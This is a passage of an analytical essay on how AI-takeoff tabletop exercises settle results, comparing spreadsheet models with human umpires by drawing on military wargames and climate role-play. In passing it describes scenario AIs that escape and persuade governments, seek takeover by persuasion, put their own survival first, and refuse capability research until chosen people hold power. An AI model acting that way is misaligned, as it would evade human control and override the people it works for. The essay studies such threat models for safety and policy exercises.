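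Some orders don't correspond to any input in the spreadsheet. Contrary Research's examples include a treaty with China in which the two countries test AI systems together and are open about their compute. The spreadsheet has no input for trust, so the umpire has to decide what the treaty changes. It could slow both sides' research, make theft easier, or have no effect until somebody breaks it. The model can calculate the consequences only after the umpire has chosen.

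### From a figure to an ability

At the end of the round, A has an effective compute of 2.94 and a research speed of 2.45. A's player will want to know what the company's AI can now do, and so will the government player, who is wondering whether it is dangerous.

One source of answers is Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to *AI 2027*. They estimate the research speed-up that would come with each of four milestones:

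| Research speed-up | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 5 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| 25 | Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best human AI researcher's whole job |
| 250 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research |
| 2,000 | Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

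The table is useful for setting up a game. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group's four-hour exercise opens when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. A designer could start the spreadsheet at that point by keeping A's K at 1 and setting its L to 25, which gives a research speed of 5.

Using the table to infer an ability from a calculated speed is riskier than the reverse. If A in the worked round bought two and a half times as much research compute, its speed would also be √(2.5 × 10) = 5, but its AI would be no better than before. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the speed-up as the effect of AI on software progress without significant growth in compute. An umpire should therefore look up the speed that A would have with K still at 1. That speed is 3.16, short of a superhuman coder, and the safety order makes no difference.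 The umpire could announce that A's AI does most of the routine research work but people still choose the experiments and check the results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also started from abilities and estimated the speed-ups, partly from surveys of AI researchers. They guess, for instance, that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster. An umpire who works backwards from a speed-up to an ability relies on the same guesses.

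The first three milestones describe skill at AI research, so the umpire still has to judge what else the system can do, as with METR's share of automated tasks. The newer AI Futures Model translates research ability into general ability, but this helps the umpire only a little because the AI Futures Project calls the translation "very rough".

Scenario writers fill the gap with their own judgement. The AI Futures Project kept the timeline of *AI 2027* for its competition scenario but gave AI persuasion and manipulation a larger role. In the new scenario, an escaped AI contacts leaders in several dozen countries, and more than a dozen governments start using it. An umpire could enter the same research figures for both scenarios and still have no basis for ruling on whether those leaders would listen. In the exercise with the missile strikes, one player concluded that an AI could take over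 by persuasion before it was superhuman at it, but doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the games.

A designer can write rules for some of an AI's abilities. Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour exercise in which three researchers who evaluate AI played themselves, using imaginary AI systems with a time horizon of 200 hours. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. For each simulated hour, the players typed their own actions and their AI agents' actions into a shared spreadsheet. On tasks with easily checked results, the rules gave the agents a 50 per cent chance of completing 200 hours of human work and an 80 per cent chance of completing 40 hours. Kwa decided how well the agents did on tasks that were harder to check.

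Hacking fits this kind of rule fairly well, because an attacker either gets into the system or does not. A designer could estimate how many hours an expert team would need to break into a power grid and look up the odds of success, although breaking into a defended grid is messier than the tasks behind Kwa's figures. Persuading a head of government is much harder to express this way, because nobody knows how many hours of skilled human work it takes, and for many leaders no amount would be enough.

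Kwa's exercise also produced an estimate of how much AI speeds up work. Most participants thought they had worked three to five times faster than they could with the real AI of February 2026, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Using the lower estimate, Kwa calculated that speed rises with time horizon to the power of 0.39, so doubling the time horizon makes work about 1.3 times faster. But the estimate comes from three people imagining their own productivity, and Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic. A designer who entered this figure in the spreadsheet for another exercise would be treating the participants' guess as a rule.

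When a person plays the AI, the umpire also has to allow for that person's limits. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and the AI grew more capable as the game went on. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans. If the umpire judges the AI's order only by the written plan, a system with a research speed-up of 2,000 will be no more cunning than the person playing it. To reflect the system's ability, the umpire has to grant the order more success than the written plan justifies, and decide how much more.

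## The case for letting a model compute the result

In the worked round, the umpire had to rule on everything the spreadsheet left out, from the timing of a theft to the meaning of "prioritise safety". Another umpire could have ruled differently each time, and neither the players nor a later reader could have said who was right. People who favour computed adjudication want fewer results to depend on who is running the game.

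*Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), compares Taiwan wargames held between 2016 and 2023, whose outcomes ranged from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. The games had different aims, and the review finds that American and Taiwanese chances worsened over the period, so umpires do not explain all of the spread. But when an umpire settles battles by judgement, a reader cannot separate the effect of the umpire's opinions from the other causes.

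### Equal orders and powerful umpires

Players compare how the umpire treats them. In the worked round, moving 40 per cent of research compute to safety delayed company A by about 26 days. Company B has half as many chips, but the same formula would give it the same delay for the same order. If an umpire set the delays by judgement and gave one company a month and the other a week, the team with the longer delay would want to know why. The umpire might have had a good reason, or might have been more impressed by the other team's speech.

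The same problem arises between sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that different facilitators of Intelligence Rising did not always resolve the same kinds of action in the same way, for example when ruling on the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced AI system. They call the variations small, but the safety of the most advanced system may decide whether everyone loses the game.

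Downes-Martin argues in *Adjudication* that umpires are dominant players, which is a further reason to limit their freedom. He also blames unreliable results on treating the players' decisions as a game's main output. If the umpire is the most powerful player, a record of everyone else's decisions leaves out the ones that mattered most. An umpire in round four also knows who is ahead and which ending would make the best story, whereas a designer who sets the growth rate a week earlier does not know which team it will help.

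But fixed rules give this power to the designer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also helped design it, and so pushed its stories in particular directions. They wrote the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then saw companies outpace governments in most games. They could not learn from more sessions whether real companies would do the same, because the rules already produce much of that result.

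### Assumptions on paper before play

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) make a detailed case for fixing a wargame's rules in advance. They built a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that when two people's loosely structured judgements conflict, there is "little ground for resolution", so they based their rules on past battles and weapons data and left the strategy to the players.

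Their rule for missile attacks on ships shows how this works. Suppose China fires 25 supersonic missiles at a group of American ships:

1. Fifteen per cent of the missiles fail at launch or malfunction.
2. The ships fire two interceptors at each remaining missile. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so 9 per cent of the missiles get past both.
3. Ten per cent of those miss because their guidance fails.
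4. Jamming and last-moment defences stop 70 per cent of the rest.

Multiplying these figures gives each missile about a 2 per cent chance of hitting a ship. Cancian and colleagues then added a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic error by each side and turned the result into a table. During play, someone rolls a twenty-sided die and reads the number of hits from the table. A roll of 20 destroys the whole group.

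Anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they dispute. Cancian and colleagues thought the 70 per cent figure for interceptors was optimistic, so they also ran a version in which interception worked less well. Readers can also catch plain mistakes. For example, the printed table gives two hits a probability of 15 per cent but assigns them four of the die's twenty faces, which is 20 per cent.

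Cancian and colleagues applied the same scrutiny to Assassin's Mace, a game US war colleges use for teaching. Its rules give an American F-35 and a Chinese J-20 a 50 per cent chance of destroying each other in an attack. In most past conflicts, air forces lost fewer than 1 per cent of aircraft per sortie, and the figure for the Battle of Britain was only 2 per cent. If an umpire had announced that half the aircraft were lost, critics would not have known whether the umpire was relying on a theory about modern missiles or trying to keep the game close.

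The equivalent in an AI exercise would be a page of assumptions, many of them guesses, about how fast software efficiency grows, the returns to labour and compute, and how quickly discoveries leak to rivals. A player who thinks that tripling software efficiency every year is too slow could object before the first round, when nobody knows whom a change would favour.

### From free role-play to written rules

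Intelligence Rising has moved partway from free to rigid adjudication. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the exercise began as a role-play in which participants could take any action and an expert facilitator narrated what happened. In 2019 its designers gave each team a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. They also laid out AI research as a technology tree, a chart in which some advances depend on earlier ones.

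A later online version reduced the tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Progress along the lanes largely follows written rules, while the facilitator still resolves policy actions. The rules are simple enough to use by hand. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people around a table covered with cards and dice.

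CSER says the written rules make sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and reduce the expertise that facilitators need, but it gives no measurements to support this. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed can't show whether facilitators need less expertise, because all three facilitators had helped create the game. A better test would give the same materials to people who had never seen the game.

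Record-keeping also depended on the facilitators, who were encouraged to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. A spreadsheet that calculates results can also save every round's inputs and outputs, so analysts don't have to rely on a facilitator's memory.

### Accumulation, compounding and World Climate

The strongest practical reason to compute results is that people are poor at judging how quantities build up over time. Much of the evidence for this comes from climate research. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants remove, just as a bath fills while the tap runs faster than the drain. Emissions are about twice as large as removals, so holding emissions steady would not stop the build-up, but many people believe it would.

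An umpire could easily make the same mistake about AI by ruling that a treaty stopping all purchases of new chips for a year also stops AI progress. Researchers can keep improving software on the chips they have. On the worked round's starting figures, company A's software would still become 7.5 times as efficient over the year, even with ideas getting harder to find at a moderate rate.

Compounding is harder to judge because the amount added each round also grows. Without the safety order or diminishing returns, A's software would become 32 times as efficient in four rounds. An umpire who assumed that every round adds only as much as the first would guess 6.5 times. However, that guess is close to the 7.5 times reached with diminishing returns. Computing the result prevents arithmetic errors, but it does not show which growth law is right.

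World Climate is the best-documented role-play that uses a simulation to calculate results between rounds. Participants act as delegates to UN climate talks, and a computer model called C-ROADS calculates the warming that would follow from their pledges. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. The 2,042 participants ranged from schoolchildren to people over 75.

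A session lasts one and a half to three hours. Participants form six delegations, including the United States, China and India. Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and by what percentage a year, and how much it will do to protect or plant forests. Delegations also offer money to a climate fund or request money from it. After each delegation has given a short speech, the facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, which shows the projected temperature in about a second.

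In the experience of Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first round never meets the target of keeping warming well below 2°C. The pledges often resemble those of the real Paris Agreement, which would lead to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. Participants ask why their efforts achieved so little, the facilitator explains, and they negotiate again. The model computes the temperature, so no delegation can lower it by arguing with the facilitator. A delegation that doubts the science can ask to change an assumption, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and everyone can see how the result changes.

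Survey scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose on every measure. The effect size is the average gain divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
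| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These effects are small by the usual standard, in which 0.5 is medium. Only a third of participants understood accumulation before watching a model demonstrate it, and half still did not understand it immediately afterwards. Someone who needs to get accumulation right in round two of an AI exercise should probably not work it out in their head.

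Participants who started with low scores gained much more, with effect sizes between 0.61 and 0.86 for impacts, urgency, hope and intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people with high scores had little room to improve. However, the high group's average scores fell slightly, which suggests that some of the difference is due to chance, because people who score unusually low or high on one survey tend to score nearer the average on the next.

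The study also compared facilitators from the project team with facilitators who had trained only through online materials or webinars. Gains in knowledge, urgency and intention did not clearly differ between the two groups, though hope rose more in sessions that the team ran. This is better evidence than CSER offers that a game with written rules can work without an expert in charge.

Only 42 per cent of participants returned usable surveys. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that World Climate works better than a lecture, or that C-ROADS works better than an umpire who estimates the temperature. The surveys measured what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. Several of the researchers had helped develop C-ROADS.

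World Climate also has two advantages that an AI exercise would lack. C-ROADS closely reproduces climate records since 1850 and the projections of larger models, whereas there is no past takeoff to test a takeoff model against. World Climate's players also make their pledges as dates and percentages, which go straight into the model. An AI exercise could restrict its players in the same way, but then they could propose joint testing with China or steal a rival's weights only if the designer had included those options.

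### The rule repeats, but the players do not

Computed adjudication is reproducible. The same orders, inputs and dice rolls give the same result, so analysts can replay a game to check it. Epstein's comparison of AI umpires depended on this kind of control, but outsiders can't repeat it because Epstein has not released the software that ran the exercise.

Analysts can also rerun a game with one order changed. If they remove A's safety order from the worked round, A's lead at the end is 4.6 instead of 3.8, and the whole difference is due to that order. They can't isolate an order's effect this way with a free umpire, who might rule differently the second time even if the orders were the same.

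The comparison becomes less reliable with each later round, because the players gave their recorded orders in response to a lead of 3.8. With a lead of 4.6, A might have felt secure enough to slow down, or B might have stolen the software sooner. Analysts could ask the players to continue from the changed position, but the players would already know how the first version ended.

Playing a game many times can show whether a result is typical. Cancian and colleagues ran their Taiwan game 24 times, three of them with the assumptions they thought most likely. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but took heavy losses, typically including two US aircraft carriers. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. If the team had played only that game, they would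 have drawn what they call a "highly erroneous conclusion", because other Chinese strategies did much better.

Repeating the game also showed its designers which assumptions to vary. After several games, they realised that the outcome depended heavily on whether one type of American missile could hit moving ships. The literature was unclear on this, so they ran the game both ways. Repeating an AI exercise might similarly show that the outcome depends on how quickly stolen model weights become useful, which a designer could easily have treated as a minor detail.

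The games used human umpires as well as calculation. Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022) reports that two of the umpires were doctoral students. Cancian and colleagues state in their summary that the same rules applied throughout, but later acknowledge slight changes in response to players' advice. For instance, they changed the starting forces after several participants pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea.

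The players varied much more. Two of the games differed in only one assumption, the competence of Taiwan's ground forces, but one set of players fired their missiles as fast as possible while the other saved them. An analyst who compared the totals might conclude that better Taiwanese soldiers change how quickly a side uses its missiles, when the cause was that the players were different people or wanted to try something new. Bringing back the same players does not solve this, because they learn from the previous game.

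For these reasons, Cancian and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as statistical projections. They identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 33.5 million combinations, and 24 games can cover almost none of them.

A few sessions also provide little evidence about likelihoods. Suppose a designer runs an AI exercise three times and the same company wins every time. A company with only a 37 per cent chance of winning each game would still win all three about one time in twenty. To have the same chance of winning 24 games in a row, it would need an 88 per cent chance of winning each one, so 24 straight wins would be far more informative. Even then, the estimate would apply only to games under those rules with similar players, and wouldn't show whether real companies would behave the same way.

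Simpler games can collect far more data. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of anonymous participants represented rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development over an average of ten rounds. Fixed rules made an umpire unnecessary. However, participants could not negotiate a treaty or hide a project, so the experiment left out much of what a tabletop exercise is meant to explore.

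Another option is to let AI systems play a complex game thousands of times. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in AI races with two to five players and compared their choices with published human data. Even models that could recall the rules well sometimes failed to track the state of the game or calculate expected payoffs. Behaviour also differed from model to model, so the results of thousands of games might mostly reflect how the chosen model tends to play.

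### Running a takeoff model during play

Several years ago, *Wargaming AGI Development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed exploring AI timelines and takeoff with the kind of wargame used to train military officers. It argued that the format would be concrete and transparent, and that designers should be able to vary a game's underlying assumptions.

Paradigm, an investment firm, has built part of this in its *RSI Simulator*, a game about recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI. The player runs one AI lab and invests labour, compute and data until progress accelerates by itself. The game uses the models of Cunningham and colleagues and adds others, including one in which better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs. A player can therefore learn that a brilliant AI researcher is of limited use to a lab short of chips or data.

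Paradigm chose the game's parameters for teaching purposes and states that the game is not meant as a realistic forecast. A designer who borrowed it for a policy exercise would have to set them again. The game also has only one player, so nobody else can buy the chips first, steal the software or ban the next training run.

As of December 2026, no published account describes a multi-player AI exercise that runs a full takeoff model during play. The closest games settle results in other ways. Contrary Research's game relies on its AI game master and uses no dice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes the *Day After* exercises, in which participants discuss a crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. Running a takeoff model live might still work, but claims that it would be faster or fairer than a human umpire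 are untested.

CSIS did something similar in its wargame about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *Report Launch*, a CSIS discussion of the game, explains how three linked models calculated the results. One calculated which ships were available to sail, another how many got through, and the last how much electricity Taiwan could produce from their cargo. The staff ran the models for one week of the scenario, briefed the players on the results and asked for new decisions. In some games, the players could choose how far to escalate as well as how to move cargo.

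An AI exercise could follow the same schedule, with models of compute, research and automation in place of ships, cargo and electricity. However, the blockade models' results were easier for players to use. A minister who hears that Taiwan has half its normal electricity can begin to plan for blackouts, but one who hears a figure for effective compute first needs an explanation of what it means in practice.

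## The case for leaving the result to a human umpire

A human umpire can tell players what a rival's AI can now do without first estimating its effective compute. Some professional wargamers want humans to keep making the rulings for reasons like this. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) makes the case from the US Naval War College, which has run wargames since 1887. The college's critics want computers to do more of the adjudication. The paper treats a wargame as a way to study how people decide under stress, against opponents and with incomplete information. On this view, a ruling only has to give the players a believable new problem. How a commander reacts to losing an aircraft carrier matters more than whether the carrier had a 20 or a 30 per cent chance of sinking.

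Leaving the result to a human umpire works well for an exercise meant to train officials or study how they behave. It works less well if a sponsor wants to know whether a safety pause would make a company lose its lead, because the answer depends partly on how long the pause would delay the company.

### Moves the designer did not foresee

Players invent moves that a model has no variable for. In the AI exercise where missiles destroyed data centres, a power struggle also broke out inside a US AI lab, and it began to matter who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before any user's request. A takeoff model has no input for either. The lab has the same chips, staff and software whichever faction controls it, so the model would give the same research speed as if there were no struggle. An umpire could rule that research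 stops for three weeks and that the AI obeys whoever last edited its instructions, then ask the players what they do next.

In The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, about 40 players took the parts of AI companies, governments, investors and others over three rounds. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's account of a test session in Berkeley, describes three players who represented the public, spent two rounds grumbling and then attempted some sort of coup against the US government. Someone designing a spreadsheet for compute and research would be unlikely to include a row for that. However, the game ended with the coup unresolved, so letting players try anything did not guarantee them a ruling.

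Human imagination also has limits. Compton and colleagues cite Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War and said that the college's earlier games had prepared the navy for everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. The games had used little more than model ships on a floor, which supports the view that useful games don't need advanced technology. But many players had fought that war in the game rooms, and none had thought of the kamikaze.

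The argument from invention shows that a person has to interpret unusual orders, but not that the same person should do the arithmetic that follows. Once an umpire has ruled that company A in the worked round loses three weeks out of 90 days, the spreadsheet can calculate that its software improves by a factor of 1.95 instead of 2.38.

### How the Prussian army gave up its tables

The Prussian army had a similar argument 150 years ago about Kriegsspiel, the wargame it used to train officers. Georg Leopold von Reiswitz developed an early version, which the king introduced in the army in 1812. In 1824 Reiswitz's son moved the game to an ordinary topographical map and added dice and tables. Two teams in separate rooms sent written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces. When troops met, the umpire threw dice and looked up the losses in a table that allowed for the type of troops, the distance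 and the terrain. Each turn represented two minutes, so an hour of fighting took 30 turns unless the umpire combined several.

In 1873, Jakob Meckel, a Prussian lieutenant who had fought in the Franco-Prussian War, complained that the game's rules stopped umpires from passing on their own military knowledge, and that calculating losses slowed play without making the results much more realistic (Schuurman, 2019, *A Game of Contexts*). Many umpires were also uninterested or incapable, which made play even more mechanical.

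In one of Meckel's examples, three platoons attack two across open ground. The defenders hold a strong position, and the attackers lose a third of their men on the way. The two sides now have equal numbers, so the traditional rules gave the attackers a good chance of winning. Meckel objected that the attackers' morale would have suffered long before they lost a third of their men. The rules got the arithmetic right but left out morale, which would have decided the fight.

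Meckel's solution was to keep the dice but have the umpire stop at each stage of an attack, judge the condition of the troops and choose which column of the table to use. Schuurman thinks this probably made the game more realistic but even slower. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior officer, went further and dropped the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. He took the idea from staff rides, in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops. An umpire decided the battles and was supposed to give reasons afterwards.

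Verdy's version became known as free Kriegsspiel, and the older one as rigid Kriegsspiel. Players had already been bending the rules for decades, so the change was less sudden than it looks from the dates. Most later German wargames were of the free type, and other armies copied them. Farrand Sayre, an American general, recommended the free game because the rigid one had exhausted even the Germans' patience, "and we have less patience than the Germans".

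Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, reports that officers played more often once professional judgement replaced the rules. This change was probably not the only reason. Prussia had just won three wars, and interest in everything military was high. A bibliography that Schuurman cites lists 11 German publications on wargames from 1861 to 1870 and 31 from 1871 to 1880, and Verdy's book appeared only in the second half of that later decade.

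Critics soon pointed out that free Kriegsspiel needed very good umpires. Some writers thought it suited the officers of the General Staff, while ordinary regiments might do better with rigid rules. opanalytics.ca's *Background and History of Seminar War Games* describes two later problems. Players rarely challenged the early umpires, who had fought in the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, but the umpires who replaced them when they retired had less credibility. An umpire might also defer to a player of higher rank.

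The US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2025), quotes another complaint about free Kriegsspiel, that nobody present knew how to run it properly. But Verdy had reported the same complaint about the rigid game, and blamed it on beginners who could not manage the rules, dice and tables. Both methods were short of umpires, because the rigid game needed people willing to learn the rules and the free game needed people whose judgement the players would accept.

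Only part of this history applies to AI exercises. Computers now do the table work almost instantly, so Meckel's complaint about slow calculation is mostly out of date. The objection about morale still holds, because a takeoff model can also leave out the most important factor. Free umpiring now has a weaker basis, since Verdy's umpires had seen real infantry attack and no umpire has seen an AI takeoff. Rank is also still a problem, as a researcher umpiring a room of senior officials may find it hard to tell one of them that a favourite policy has failed.

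### Precise answers from missing data

When a human umpire rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, the players can ask for the reasons and dispute them, and the umpire can change the ruling. Compton and colleagues argue that people often accept the same ruling without question if it comes from a model, especially one that displays detailed charts and probabilities. This tendency, known as automation bias, is dangerous in games about future wars because the data behind the charts are incomplete and speculative.

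Agent-based models simulate each ship or aircraft separately, and the programmer has to decide in advance how enemy forces will behave in almost every possible encounter. These guesses compound across thousands of ships and aircraft and several days of fighting. Commanders may then change real war plans to beat an enemy that behaves this way only in the model.

The worked round put company A ahead by a factor of 3.8, but that figure depends on an assumed rate of software progress. At METR's faster rate, it would be 4.3. An umpire could say only that A was well ahead and that B was unlikely to catch up through its own research. That would give the players most of what they need without implying precision that nobody has.

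Compton and colleagues also warn that players may stop thinking about their opponents and try to beat the machine. According to opanalytics.ca, many players of rigid Kriegsspiel similarly began to use and abuse the rules to win. Players could exploit the worked round too. If B steals A's software at the end of the round, B finishes with A's software level however little research it has done. A player who noticed this could move all of B's researchers and research compute to other work just before every theft, with no loss in the spreadsheet. A human umpire could rule that a company with no active research team would struggle to use what it had stolen.

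Compton and colleagues present no measurements of how often players trust a computed ruling too much. Players may also defer to a confident expert, so a fair test would compare deference to computed rulings with deference to experts. These critics would still allow some use of models. Experts meet at the Naval War College to agree on the odds for common types of combat, and umpires look these up in tables during games. Simulations run in advance can supply a range of likely results for such tables. The critics also accept that models can help work out which sensors detect which forces, because that depends mostly on physics.

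Their objection is therefore strongest where data are scarce, and the data available for questions in AI exercises vary widely. The number of chips a factory can deliver in three months is fairly well suited to calculation. Estimating how much an AI that nobody has built would speed up research is closer to guessing what an enemy commander will do, and a precise figure for it deserves much less trust.

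### Where the time goes

Vego quotes a German general's warning that "a tedious war game is the grave of interest". A good umpire can keep play moving by skipping the parts where little happens. In Verdy's game, both sides moved freely until the umpire decided that they had come within sight of each other, and then play went turn by turn. Pacific Strategy, an exercise about Taiwan at the US Army War College, slows down in a similar way. Its first day covers six months, its second has two turns of a month each, and its third covers 72 hours in two turns. A spreadsheet can also change pace if the designer makes the length of a round an input.

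The AI Futures Project advertises its human-umpired exercise as a four-hour session for 8 to 14 people. Adler played in a session of about a dozen people. At half an hour per round, eight rounds would fill the four hours, leaving no time for an introduction or a discussion afterwards.

One person who had played in both an AI Futures session and The Endgame said they lasted more than six hours and an hour and a half, respectively, and felt that they had learned about as much from each. This is only one person's impression, and anyone who plays a second game on the same subject starts with what they learned from the first, but it suggests that a short game can be worth running. The comparison doesn't show whether computed adjudication is slow, because game masters made the rulings in both games.

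Delays come from collecting the orders, translating them into inputs, computing the result and explaining it. Separating these four sources helps show what a model would change.

Collecting orders can be the longest part of a turn. In Pacific Strategy, each team has an hour to submit a plan for gathering intelligence. The turn ends with a 30-minute briefing, for which students also prepare a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The instructors then rule on the moves with help from a language model. War Room reports that one instructor announces the main results immediately, while the others prepare a detailed report that arrives 30 to 60 minutes later. Together, these stages take two to two and a half hours. An instant ruling could save at most the final 30 to 60 minutes, part of which is spent writing the report. Students spend most of the remaining time planning, which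 is what they are there to practise.

A model adds delay because the umpire has to translate each team's orders into numbers. No published exercise reports how long this takes, but if six teams submit two orders each and each order takes roughly three minutes to translate, the total is 36 minutes, longer than one of Adler's rounds. An umpire without a model also has to interpret orders but can leave some of them vague. The umpire might respond to "prioritise safety" by saying that the company's next system will be late and better tested, without deciding whether the delay is one week or four. A form that accepts only percentages would avoid most of the translation but would stop teams from inventing moves.

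A model can compute the result in seconds at most, as C-ROADS does in World Climate. This saves the time an umpire would spend deliberating, and it saves the most time when the orders arrive as numbers.

Explaining a ruling takes time under either method, but an umpire who reached it in words already has most of the explanation, while one who starts from a figure for effective compute still has to say what it means for the players. Free adjudication also slows down when basic facts are missing. Instructors in Pacific Strategy repeatedly faced questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours or how much ammunition there is on Guam. War Room recommends that everyone agree on such figures beforehand, to speed up rulings and to stop competitive students from "calling foul". The instructors also had to check the language model's reports because they sometimes contained invented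 details.

Computed adjudication is thus slow mainly in games with free-form orders. If orders follow a fixed form, a human umpire who stops to think is likely to be slower than the computation.

### What players need to know before they act

The Endgame also shows what can go wrong when nearly everything depends on the umpire. It had no resource system. Players could declare actions such as a company releasing a new model or China launching a cyberattack. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, players could not tell what the game master would allow, such as whether they could build chip factories in the Texas desert, or do that and something else in the same round.

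Phoenix kept the rules light so that people could learn the game quickly. The designer accepts that reason but wants a future version to limit actions with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. To build a factory, a company would then have to commit money and skilled people that it could otherwise use to train a model.

A free umpire also needs time to judge well. Suppose 39 of the players in The Endgame formed 13 teams of three, and each team gave one order a round for three rounds. The game master would have had 90 minutes to resolve 39 orders, or about two minutes and 20 seconds for each, even if no time went to briefings or negotiation. The person who had played both games felt that the game master in each had too little time and had to make quick ad hoc calls. They wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies.

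Resource limits would solve the first of these problems without computing the result. Players could receive tokens for compute, money and staff, with a printed list of how many tokens common actions require. They would know which actions they had the resources for, and the umpire would still decide what those actions led to. Players would also give fewer orders, because their tokens would run out.

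Accuracy is harder to achieve. A takeoff model could produce a consistent answer about chips or research staff in seconds, which a hurried game master can't promise, but nobody could check that answer against a real takeoff. The umpire would also still have to decide the outcome of a coup or a fight over a lab's computers before the model could calculate anything.

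## Designs that combine a model with an umpire

An exercise can use an umpire to rule on events such as coups and a quantitative model to calculate figures such as growth rates. The designer then has to decide when to run the model and who makes the final ruling. The designer can finish the forecasting before the exercise starts, run the model every round and let the umpire correct the result, or wait until play is over to use the model. More recently, some organisers have given part or all of the umpire's job to a language model.

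### A schedule prepared in advance

The AI Futures Project does its forecasting before play. In the session that Adler describes, AI abilities rise at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast, which has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The facilitator needs no spreadsheet to know how capable the AI is, because the date gives the answer. A round then has four steps:

1. The facilitator moves the date forward and describes what the AI can now do.
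2. The players negotiate and choose their actions.
3. The facilitator rules on any action that someone contests.
4. If the outcome is genuinely uncertain, a die roll settles it.

The exercise opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when the superhuman coder has already been built and its weights stolen. The AI Futures Project starts there because it is the last part of the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", so the schedule covers the months that its own forecasters trust least. The project thinks major government intervention is unlikely before that point, but expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

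Local groups have changed the details. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* whose scenario opens in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world. Each round covers one to three months. In Munich, Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* offered one-month rounds, starting in May 2027.

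A dice roll also sets the AI's goals. Adler, who played the AI, rolled at the start and got a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. A designer could also roll for the pace of progress, which is uncertain but fixed in the schedule. A roll of 12 or less on a twenty-sided die could select a fast schedule and a higher roll a slow one, to match the 60 per cent chance that one AI Futures forecaster gives to superintelligence within three years of automated coding.

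The players' power to change the pace depends largely on the facilitator. Most sessions end with superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project, but players have sometimes departed from the schedule. In one variant, a US government that took the danger very seriously led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another session, the American AI refused to do more capability research until people it trusted were in power. The public descriptions of the exercise give no rule for how long such moves delay AI progress, so the facilitator has to decide the length of the delay.

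The length of a round also affects how many chances the players get to agree on a pause. The original exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence, so they get three chances with three-month rounds and nine with one-month rounds.

A designer could treat delays more consistently by giving each company its own clock. In the worked round, company A's safety order cut its research speed by 23 per cent, so a 90-day round would move A only about 70 days along the schedule. A complete pause would stop the clock, and a rival that stole A's weights would move its own clock towards A's. The same 20-day delay sets A back much further later in the schedule. Measured at the ordinary human pace, A loses 100 days of progress at a research speed-up of 5 and almost 14 years at a speed-up of 250.

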